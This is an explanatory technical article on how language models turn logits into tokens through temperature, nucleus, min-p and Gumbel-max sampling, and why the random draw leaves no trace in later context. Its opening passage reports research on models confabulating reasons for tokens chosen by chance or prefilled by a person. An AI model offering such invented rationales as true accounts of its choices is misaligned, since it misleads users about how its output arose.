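# Why a language model's context carries no record of which tokens were sampled by chance

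## How a language model writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes the probability that each token, a word or word piece from a fixed list, comes next. A separate program, the sampler, then picks one token, usually at random and in proportion to the probabilities. That token is added to the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities and the random number the sampler used are not added to the text.

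Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name one fruit. The network gives "apple" a probability of 0.90, "plum" 0.05, "fig" 0.03 and "pear" 0.02. A real network would also spread a little probability over many thousands of other tokens. This time the sampler picks "pear", and the user asks why the model chose it. The model will probably offer a reason, such as that pears are sweet or that apple seemed too obvious. But "apple" was 45 times as likely as "pear", and the sampler picked "pear" only because of the random number it drew.

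Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that a reason of this kind may be a confabulation, a rationale the model composes after the choice is already in the text. In the paper's example, a user tells a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and answer only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. If the sampler always takes the most likely token up to that last question, every replay of the game reaches the question in the same state. If the sampler then picks at random, one replay may answer 7 and another 3, but the replays cannot have held different numbers beforehand.

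In the fruit case, however, the network had computed a high probability for "apple" before "pear" appeared, and an accurate answer to the user's question would mention that. Whether a model can recover that probability depends on what the system keeps from one step to the next.

### From text to probabilities

The entries in the list are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The full list is the model's vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of them are fragments of words. Each token has an ID number, and the network receives only these numbers. Barolo says earlier chatbots could not count the letter r in "strawberry" because their input contained token IDs and no letters.

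The context is the sequence of tokens the network receives as input. It can contain the user's message, hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, documents, earlier turns of the conversation, and the tokens the model has already written in its current reply.

A forward pass is one run of the network over the context. The network first replaces each token ID with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned for that token during training. A stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred, then updates each vector using information from other positions. Every position ends up with its own final vector, and the one at the last position determines the prediction for the next token.

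Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through this last step with numbers small enough to check by hand. Their toy model serves a customer-support desk and has a vocabulary of four actions: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. The final vector at the last position, $h$, has two entries, 1.0 and 0.5. Each vocabulary token $i$ has a learned vector $w_i$ and a learned constant $b_i$, and its raw score, or logit, is

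$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i .$$

For "look up the order", the learned vector is (2.0, 1.0) and the constant is zero, so the logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three logits are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

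In the toy case the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The logits for "apple", with probability 0.90, and "pear", with probability 0.02, differ by ln 45, or about 3.8.

### Where chance enters

The forward pass involves no random draws. Hydari and Iqbal examine the likely sources of randomness. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, operates during training, and standard software disables it when the model is in use. Some models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks out of many, but the input determines that routing. Given the same weights, context and arithmetic, the network computes the same logits every time.

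The arithmetic does vary a little, however. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Companies that serve models process many users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same request can therefore receive slightly different logits when the service is busy than when it is quiet.

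These differences are usually in the last digits, but they can change the output. Even a sampler that always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) may not give the same answer every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a last-bit difference can swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal. The swapped token then changes the context for everything after it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews work which found that batch size, the number and type of graphics processors, and numerical precision all changed the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding. Rounding matters when scores are nearly tied, but it could not plausibly lift "pear" over "apple" when they are 3.8 logits apart.

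Most of the randomness comes from the sampler. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the sampler as a function that takes the network's probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1, and returns a token. If the four fruits are placed end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, "apple" covers 0 to 0.90, "plum" 0.90 to 0.95, "fig" 0.95 to 0.98, and "pear" 0.98 to 1. The sampler picks the fruit whose stretch contains the random number, so 0.42 yields "apple" and 0.99 yields "pear". Most chat services also apply settings such as temperature and top-p, which reshape the probabilities or drop the least likely tokens before the sampler picks one.

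### What later positions can read

Once the sampler has picked a token, the software looks up that token's embedding and feeds it to the network as the newest position in the context. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes this step formally, with the sampled token's embedding as the input representation for the next time step. To predict the token after "pear", the network uses attention to draw on every token so far.

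In each layer, every position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information is relevant to the position, the key encodes what kind of information the position contains, and the value holds the information it passes on. To update a position, the layer compares its query with its own key and those of all earlier positions, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the context has three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The query at "please" matches the key at "order" best, giving weights of 0.31 for "refund", 0.44 for "order" and 0.25 for "please" itself. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel in each layer.

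In text models of this type, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The computation at "please" can therefore use information from "order", but not the reverse. This means the keys and values at a position don't change once the network has computed them. Software stores them in a key-value cache, so each new token requires computation only at its own position. The cache saves time without changing what the network computes, apart from the rounding effects already described.

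In the fruit example, the model predicted "apple" with near certainty at the last position before "pear". The keys and values from that position stay in the cache, and later positions, including that of "pear", cannot change them. When the user asks "why pear?", every position in the question and in the model's answer can attend to them. They are not a copy of the final probabilities, and how much of the prediction they reveal varies by layer, but they give the model information beyond the tokens themselves.

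### Surprisal and entropy

Two quantities describe how expected a token was and how uncertain the network was before it appeared. The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s(x) = -\ln p(x) .$$

Surprisal is measured in nats. Each side of a fair coin has a probability of one half, so its surprisal is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A certain event has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. "Apple", with a probability of 0.90, has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, and "pear", with a probability of 0.02, has a surprisal of 3.91 nats.

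Entropy is the average surprisal to expect when a token is drawn from the model's own distribution. Each possible token contributes its surprisal, weighted by its probability:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x) .$$

For the fair coin, both sides have the same surprisal, so the entropy is also 0.69 nats. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy drops to 0.33 nats, because heads has low surprisal and tails is rare. The four fruits have an entropy of 0.43 nats. Entropy is a property of the whole distribution and is fixed before the sampler acts, whereas surprisal is a property of the token that was sampled. Some papers call surprisal "surprise".

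### Base models, post-trained models and prefill

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model. The network processes trillions of tokens of existing text and adjusts its weights to lower the surprisal of each token that came next. The training program always supplies the real next token, whatever the network predicted, so pre-training never has the model continue from tokens it sampled itself. If a base model receives a question, it continues the document, which may mean writing an answer or more questions.

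In the second stage, developers train the model further to act as an assistant, for example by having it imitate good replies and then rewarding replies that people prefer or that solve a task. The result is called a post-trained model, and nearly all public chatbots are of this type.

Post-training changes how uncertain a model is, at least when it writes its own replies. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports the entropy at each position for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. On the model's own chat replies the median was 0.02 nats, about the entropy of a coin that lands heads 997 times in 1,000. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, close to that of a fair six-sided die. The two conditions also differ in the kind of text and the chat formatting, so the gap does not measure the effect of authorship alone. It suggests that at most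 positions in a chatbot's replies, sampling has little effect on which token is chosen, and that chance choices like "pear" concentrate at the minority of positions where the network spreads its probability more widely.

Prefill is text that someone else places in the model's reply as if the model had written it. The model then continues from there. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for software developers, the user asks about a favourite colour, and the developer has already written the start of a reply that chooses green and stops at the word "because". To finish the sentence, the model must give a reason for a choice that a person made for it, much like the model that has to explain "pear".

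Companies do not always allow prefill. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, can return an error if they contain a prefill or set the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can still write anything into the context. Researchers often do this to choose the improbable word themselves instead of waiting for the sampler to produce one. Models sometimes notice the inserted words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models typically answered, correctly, that they had not intended the words placed in their replies.

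A prefilled "pear" and a sampled "pear" look the same in the text, but only the sampled one was chosen by chance, meaning that the same context and probabilities could have produced another token. An "apple" sampled with probability 0.90 was also chosen by chance, since a random number of 0.99 would have selected "pear" instead. A token chosen by greedy decoding was not, and neither was a token that changed because of rounding, since the probabilities themselves had shifted slightly.

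The definition does not require true randomness. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that samplers normally use a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting value, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, with the same seed; under matched conditions, the two should write identical text. Someone who knew the seed could have predicted "pear", but the network could not, because it receives neither the seed nor the number the generator produces.

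## How temperature and nucleus sampling choose a token

The sampler usually divides the logits by the temperature, discards the least likely tokens, and uses a random number to pick one of the tokens that remain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model can continue "My favourite fruit is the" with only five tokens, whose logits are 3 for "apple", 2 for "mango", 1 for "pear", 0 for "fig" and −1 for "quince". These logits give "apple" a lower probability than the 0.90 it had in the chatbot example, so the sampler has more influence on the result.

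### Temperature

Temperature, written $T$, is a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

At a temperature of 1, this is the ordinary softmax. "Apple" contributes $e^3$, or 20.09, and the five fruits together contribute 31.56, so "apple" has a probability of 0.636. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, which widens the gaps between them and raises "apple" to 0.865. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and lowers "apple" to 0.429. The last column of the table also applies nucleus sampling, which sets some probabilities to zero by a rule explained below.

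| Fruit | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 3 | 0.865 | 0.636 | 0.429 | 0.665 |
| mango | 2 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| pear | 1 | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.158 | 0.090 |
| fig | 0 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0 |
| quince | −1 | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the fruits. Its effect on any two of them depends only on the gap between their logits:

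$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T} .$$

The logit for "apple" is one higher than the logit for "mango", so "apple" is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.6 times as likely at 2. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, and doubling the temperature takes its square root. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "apple" approaches 1. As the temperature grows without limit, the probability of each of the five fruits approaches 0.2.

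Entropy rises with temperature, from 0.46 nats at 0.5 to 1.00 at 1 and 1.39 at 2. The maximum for five tokens is ln 5, or 1.61. The surprisal of "pear" falls from 4.15 nats at 0.5 to 2.45 at 1 and 1.85 at 2. Pre-training adjusts the network to lower surprisal under the plain softmax, which has a temperature of 1, so sampling at 1 follows the network's own estimate of what comes next. Choosing any other temperature is a deliberate departure from that estimate.

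### Drawing a token by intervals

The sampler draws from these five fruits the same way it draws from the chatbot's four. At a temperature of 1, the running total of the probabilities is 0.636 after "apple", 0.871 after "mango", 0.957 after "pear", 0.988 after "fig" and 1 after "quince". The sampler returns the first fruit whose running total exceeds its random number $u$.

If $u$ is 0.93, the totals for "apple" and "mango" are below it, and the sampler stops at "pear". If $u$ is 0.30, it stops at "apple". Any number from 0.871 to 0.957 would also have produced "pear", so you can't tell from the token alone which one the generator returned.

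The order of the fruits along the line is arbitrary, because each fruit's chance depends only on the length of its stretch. In alphabetical order, "fig" would come directly after "apple" and cover the stretch from 0.636 to 0.668, so a random number of 0.65 would give "fig" instead of "mango".

### The Gumbel-max method

A sampler can reach the same probabilities without adding them up. In the Gumbel-max method, it generates a separate random number $u_i$ for every token and converts each one into noise:

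$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i) .$$

The sampler adds noise $g_i$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to $z_i/T$ and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose the five random numbers are 0.20 for "apple", 0.50 for "mango", 0.85 for "pear", 0.60 for "fig" and 0.40 for "quince". The noise values are then −0.48, 0.37, 1.82, 0.67 and 0.09. At a temperature of 1, adding the noise to the logits gives 2.52 for "apple", 2.37 for "mango", 2.82 for "pear", 0.67 for "fig" and −0.91 for "quince". "Pear" has the highest total and is chosen, even though its logit is 2 lower than that of "apple", because its noise is 2.30 higher.

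The proof that "pear" wins with probability 0.086 over many draws takes one integral. A Gumbel variable falls below a value $g$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-g})$. For token $i$ to win, its total must land at some value $x$ while every other total falls below $x$. With $S$ for the sum of all the $e^{z_j}$, and a temperature of 1, adding up over every possible $x$ gives

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_i - x}\, e^{-S e^{-x}}\, dx = \frac{e^{z_i}}{S} ,$$

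which is the softmax probability. For any other temperature, $z_i/T$ takes the place of $z_i$ throughout.

Multiplying every total by $T$ does not change which is highest, so picking the highest $z_i/T + g_i$ is the same as picking the highest $z_i + T g_i$. Temperature therefore controls how much noise the sampler adds to the logits, and at zero it adds none. With the same five random numbers and a temperature of 0.5, "apple" scores 2.76 and "pear" 1.91, so the sampler picks "apple".

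Interval sampling and the Gumbel-max method give each token the same probability, but the same seed will generally lead to different text. At each position, interval sampling uses one random number, whereas the Gumbel-max method uses one for every token in the vocabulary.

### Greedy decoding

In this example, greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, picks "apple" every time. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software skips the random draw at that setting. According to Google's *Content generation parameters*, the service always selects the most probable token when the temperature is zero.

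Greedy decoding suits tasks with one right answer. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) makes a similar point about beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the one with the highest total probability. The paper's examples are translation and question answering, where the source text or the question tightly limits the output.

For stories and other open-ended text, the results are much worse. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found that methods which maximise probability produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a repeating loop. This was surprising because training models to maximise the probability of real text works well. But people do not always write the most predictable word, so a text made entirely of predictable words is unusual. For a related fault, in which a model goes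 on generating without end, Google's guide suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1.

### Removing the unlikely tokens

Sampling from the full distribution has the opposite problem. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2019 had an "unreliable tail" of very many improbable tokens whose probabilities the models estimate badly. If 100,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, together they account for one draw in ten. Even if the whole tail had a probability of only 0.001 at each step, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one token from it. That token would then be part of the context for everything that follows.

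*Top-k sampling* keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With $k$ equal to 2, only "apple" and "mango" remain, with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* credits the method to a 2018 paper by Fan and colleagues and describes its weakness as ignoring entropy. A fixed number of tokens is too many in some places and too few in others. After "The capital of France is", hardly more than one continuation makes sense, while after "My favourite fruit is the" there may be dozens.

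*Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, was Holtzman and colleagues' answer. It fixes the amount of probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. The sampler goes down the list from the most likely token until the probabilities add up to at least $p$. These tokens form the nucleus $S_p$. Every other token gets a probability of zero, and the sampler rescales the rest:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S_p} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \text{ in } S_p .$$

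With a temperature of 1 and $p$ at 0.9, "apple" and "mango" have a combined probability of only 0.871, so the sampler adds "pear", which brings the total to 0.957, and stops. Dividing each probability by 0.957 gives 0.665 for "apple", 0.245 for "mango" and 0.090 for "pear". The stretch for "pear" now runs from 0.910 to 1, so a random number of 0.93 still gives "pear", and so does 0.97, which used to give "fig".

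Sources disagree slightly about the boundary. The 2021 paper on beam search requires the total to exceed $p$, while Google's *Model parameters*, a guide for app developers, requires it only to reach $p$. In the guide's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 leaves only the first two. For the chatbot that gave "apple" exactly 0.90, a top-p of 0.9 would keep only "apple" under Google's rule. The paper's rule would also keep "plum", and both rules would exclude "pear".

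Holtzman and colleagues judged nucleus sampling the best method then available for generating long text, based on human ratings of quality and on diversity. It was less clear why the method works, and *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offered a theoretical explanation. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, including tokens that could never come next in real text. The paper proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that the sampler picks only tokens that could really occur at that point.

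The network's design causes part of the trouble. Its final vector has thousands of entries at most, while the vocabulary may have 200,000 tokens, so the network cannot set every logit independently, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. Finlayson and colleagues used this limit to identify, without a probability threshold, some tokens whose true probability must be above zero. Their method beat threshold-based ones in automatic and human evaluations, though these tested open-ended text sampled close to greedily.

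A cut-off also removes good tokens. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 excludes "fig" and "quince", which are sensible answers, along with any nonsense.

*Min-p sampling* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a min-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the threshold is a tenth of 0.636, or 0.064, and the same three fruits remain. *Turning Up the Heat: Min-p Sampling for Creative and Coherent LLM Outputs* (2024) proposed the method to make high temperatures usable.

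High temperatures cause problems when the vocabulary is large. Suppose the model could also continue with any of 10,000 nonsense tokens, each with a logit of −10. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is 1.4 per cent, and nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.9 removes them all. At a temperature of 2, their combined probability is 87 per cent, and the same top-p keeps about 8,800 of them, so most draws produce nonsense. Min-p at 0.1 removes them all, because "apple" is still more than 600 times as likely as any one of them. It also keeps all five fruits, preserving the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide.

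The example favours min-p because all the nonsense tokens have the same low logit, far below the logits of the sensible ones. Where sensible and nonsensical tokens have similar probabilities, no threshold of this kind can separate them. Top-k with $k = 5$ would have done equally well, but choosing that value requires knowing in advance that there are five fruits.

### The order of the steps

Two samplers with the same settings can give different results if they apply temperature and top-p in different orders. Take the five fruits again, without the nonsense tokens, at a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9.

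If the sampler applies the temperature first, "apple", "mango" and "pear" add up to only 0.846, so the nucleus must also include "fig". The rescaled probabilities are 0.455 for "apple", 0.276 for "mango", 0.167 for "pear" and 0.102 for "fig". If the sampler makes the nucleus cut first, it uses the probabilities at a temperature of 1 and keeps only "apple", "mango" and "pear". Applying the temperature then gives them probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. A random number of 0.93 therefore selects "fig" when the temperature comes first and "pear" when the cut comes first, because the cut has already removed "fig".

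The order matters more with a long tail. With the 10,000 nonsense tokens back in the vocabulary, applying top-p before temperature still leaves three fruits, while applying temperature first also keeps thousands of nonsense tokens. Top-k keeps the same tokens whether it comes before or after temperature, because temperature does not change their ranking. The order of top-k and top-p can matter, however. With a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.7, applying top-k first and rescaling gives "apple" a probability of 0.731, so top-p keeps only "apple", whereas applying top-p first keeps "mango" too.

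Google's *Model parameters* describes applying top-k first, then top-p, then temperature in the final draw, with defaults of 40 for top-k and 0.95 for top-p. Other software may use a different order, so "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" does not fully specify how a text was sampled. Developers can also change the logits before any of these steps. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the developer chooses. Adding −100 bans the token, and adding 100 forces the sampler to pick it.

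### Why greedy decoding still varies

Rounding error can change the output even of greedy decoding. In a 2025 post, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab argue against a common explanation of why the rounding varies between runs. They say the variation mostly doesn't come from graphics processors doing thousands of additions at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order. They ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor and got exactly the same result each time. They also write that a language model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which part of the processor finishes first.

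The variation comes from the batch size. Kernels, the small programs that run on the processor, divide their work according to the number of requests in the batch. With a large batch, one core can add up all the numbers for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split a single sum across several of them and combine the parts at the end, which changes the order of addition. The server would produce the same output again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user can't control what others send.

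He's team measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so the two continuations must have had nearly equal probabilities.

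When the team replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence that batch size was the cause in their setup. An early version of the fix was slow, taking 55 seconds on a test with a smaller model that took 26 with the standard software. Some improvement reduced this to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar mode for SGLang, another program for running models, that is 24 to 55 per cent slower depending on the configuration. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and work that needs reproducible results.

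Reasoning models are especially sensitive to small rounding differences because they write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a difference in the early tokens can change the rest of the chain.

Rounding can also affect ordinary sampling, even with the same random number, because it moves the boundaries between the stretches very slightly. A random number that falls almost exactly on the boundary between "apple" and "mango" could therefore select either one. This is rare for a single token but more likely to happen at least once over thousands. On its reference page, OpenAI still describes a seed setting intended to make repeated requests return the same result, but marks it as deprecated and does not guarantee determinism.

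### Who can set the temperature

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can choose any of these settings, but companies' services increasingly don't allow this, at least for their newest models.

OpenAI's reference page allows a temperature from 0 to 2 and a top-p from 0 to 1, advises changing only one of them, and warns that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, developers who compared the models reported that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning effort is "none". According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer a reasoning effort of "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If GPT-6 follows the same pattern as GPT-5.2, developers can set the temperature for Sol and Luna but not for Astra, though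 this extrapolates from users' reports about an older model.

Anthropic has removed the choice of sampling settings in stages. According to its announcement, Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p, but not both in one request. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that for Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and for Claude Sonnet 5, setting temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but its default returns an error. The guide recommends using the prompt to influence the model's behaviour instead, and says that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on the older models.

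Moonshot AI fixes both the temperature and the top-p of its Kimi K2.6 model, with top-p at 0.95. Among its earlier models, the default temperature is 0.6 for Kimi K2, 1.0 for the reasoning version of K2, and 0 for moonshot-v1. A developer who keeps these defaults would therefore get greedy decoding from moonshot-v1 and unmodified probabilities from the reasoning version of K2.

Google's newer Flash models have also moved away from letting users control sampling. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* calls temperature, top-p and top-k deprecated and tells developers to remove them from their requests. *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which covers an earlier model, says that the service ignores any custom value. A developer who sets that model's temperature to 0 gets text sampled at the temperature Google chose, and may wrongly believe it came from greedy decoding.

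## Why the random draw leaves no trace in later inputs

Only the chosen token goes into the context, so the random number and the sampling settings can affect the network's later computation only through that token. The model that wrote the text is therefore in much the same position as a developer who cannot see from the text that the service ignored their temperature setting.

### The argument in three equations

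Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, $p_t$ the probabilities the network computes from it, $u_t$ the random number and $s_t$ the sampler's settings. In the Gumbel-max method, $u_t$ stands for the whole list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary. One step of generation is then

$$p_t = f(c_t), \qquad y_t = g(p_t, u_t, s_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, y_t) ,$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ is the sampler and $y_t$ is the token it picks. The probabilities at the next step are therefore

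$$p_{t+1} = f(c_t, y_t) .$$

Neither $u_t$ nor $s_t$ appears on the right-hand side. If two runs have the same context and the same token, the network receives the same input and, apart from rounding, computes the same activations in every layer. Each later token is chosen with a new random number, but the same reasoning applies at every step as long as the two runs contain the same tokens.

The key-value cache also carries no trace of the random draw. The model computes the keys and values for the token before "pear" before the sampler acts. It then computes those for "pear" from that token's embedding and the earlier keys and values, so the random number is not an input to either calculation.

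*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same structure as a structural equation model, a tool from causal inference that separates a system's random inputs from everything that follows from them. In this causal model, which uses the Gumbel-max method, the noise at a position directly affects only the token at that position. The causal model also covers settings such as top-k, because the software can lower the logits of the excluded tokens to a large negative value before it adds the noise.

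### Four ways to arrive at "pear"

A model can complete "My favourite fruit is the" with "pear" for different reasons. The table uses the five fruits from the previous section.

| How "pear" got there | Settings | Random number | Could the sampler have picked another fruit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Sampling | temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.97 | Yes |
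| Greedy decoding | "apple" and "mango" banned | None | No |
| A person typed it | None | None | The sampler did not run |

Greedy decoding would normally pick "apple", but here a developer has added −100 to the logits of "apple" and "mango", so "pear" has the highest logit.

In all four cases the next input is the same sentence, so if the user then asks whether the sampler picked the word by chance, the network computes the same probabilities for its answer. The correct answer is yes in the two cases with random numbers and no in the cases with the ban and the typed word. If the model answers yes with probability 0.7, it is right 70 per cent of the time after a random draw and 30 per cent of the time otherwise. Training could teach a model to guess based on which of these histories is most common, but its answer would still have the same probabilities in all four cases.

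The network only computes probabilities, whether a word in its context was typed or sampled. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether companies run the models they advertise, notes that a network performs the same mathematical operations on prompt tokens as on tokens it has just generated. Processing a whole text at once is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token, because the hardware can work on many positions in parallel. The two methods can round differently, so the last digits of the activations might hold a faint clue to how the server grouped its work, but not to the random number used to sample a token.

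This creates a problem for verification methods in which a company submits its text along with fingerprints, which are compressed copies of the network's activations. The verifier runs the same model over the text and compares the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. The activations show only that the model could have processed the text, which is true of any text.

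So the next input omits the random number, the settings, the runners-up and the fact that a sampler ran. In the Gumbel-max example from the previous section, "pear" beat "apple" by 2.82 to 2.52. Running the network again would show that "apple" was the most likely fruit, but not that it lost by only 0.30 in that draw.

### Working backwards to the draw

The probabilities are easier to recover than the random draw. Anyone with the weights can recompute them from the earlier context, and the model's cached keys and values still contain a trace of them.

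An observer who has the probabilities, the token and the settings can also narrow down the random number. For example, under interval sampling with a temperature of 1 and no top-p, if the token is "pear", the number was between 0.871 and 0.957. Less probable tokens cover shorter intervals, so they narrow the number down more. If the token is "apple", with a probability of 0.90, the number could be anywhere in nine tenths of the range. The information gained about the number, in nats, equals the token's surprisal under the probabilities the sampler used.

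This inference also requires knowing which method the sampler used. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most modern inference software, including the widely used vLLM, uses Gumbel-max because it runs more efficiently on graphics processors, while some software from Hugging Face uses intervals. With Gumbel-max, there is no single number to narrow down, and the observer knows only that the noise for "pear" was large enough to overcome its lower logit.

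Ravfogel and colleagues use a procedure called hindsight Gumbel sampling to generate noise that fits an observed text. For "pear" it works as follows:

- Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of all the $e^{z_j}$, which is ln 31.56, or 3.45. Assign this total to "pear".
- Draw a total for each other fruit from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that fruit's own logit, restricted to values below the total for "pear".
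- Subtract each fruit's logit from its total. What remains is the noise.

The unshifted Gumbel distribution has an average of 0.58, so the winning total averages 4.03 whichever fruit won. The logit of "pear" is 1, so its inferred noise averages 3.03. Had "apple" won, its noise would have averaged 1.03. In general, the winner's noise averages 0.58 plus its surprisal, so it is higher on average when a less probable token wins.

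The procedure produces a plausible draw, though probably not the real one. One run might give "pear" a noise value of 3.48 and "apple" −0.36, whereas the actual values in the earlier example were 1.82 and −0.48. Both sets produce "pear", and nobody can tell from the text which occurred.

The choice of method also affects what an observer would conclude about the same draw at another temperature. Suppose the draw gave "pear" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, interval sampling would always give "mango", because "mango" would cover the stretch from 0.865 to 0.982, which contains every number that gave "pear" at 1. Under Gumbel-max, the noise from the earlier example gives "apple" at 0.5, but some other noise that gave "pear" at 1 would still give "pear". Each fruit has the same probability under both methods at every temperature, so no amount of sampled text could show which answer is correct.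 Ravfogel and colleagues assume Gumbel noise, partly because it has precedent in research on human decisions, and acknowledge that other choices are possible.

They wanted to see how changing a model affects a particular sentence. They infer noise for the sentence, change the model, and generate again with the same noise, so that any difference comes from the change to the model. In one test they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the new versions mentioned Rome, and many differed in unrelated details too. This is useful evidence about the edit even if the inferred noise is not the noise that a sampler once used.

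The procedure returns noise for any text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates altered versions of student writing. It uses a language model as a stand-in for the process that produced a text, infers noise that would have led the model to produce that text, and replays the noise to control how closely new text resembles the original. The same calculation would produce plausible random numbers for a "pear" that a person typed, even though no draw took place.

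Karvonen and colleagues propose a check in which the company and a verifier share the seed. The verifier runs the model over the text, regenerates the noise from the seed and computes how far the reported token falls short of the one that should have won. With the noise from the earlier example, "pear" has a shortfall of zero, "apple" 0.30 and "quince" 3.73. Rounding occasionally changes which of two close tokens wins, so the verifier averages the shortfall over many tokens.

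In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the company followed the agreed settings. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the test detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. A person typing the reply would face a similar problem, because each word would have to match a token that the seed had already determined. The seed is therefore a record of the draws, but it is stored with the sampler and the network never receives it.

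### Evidence of the temperature

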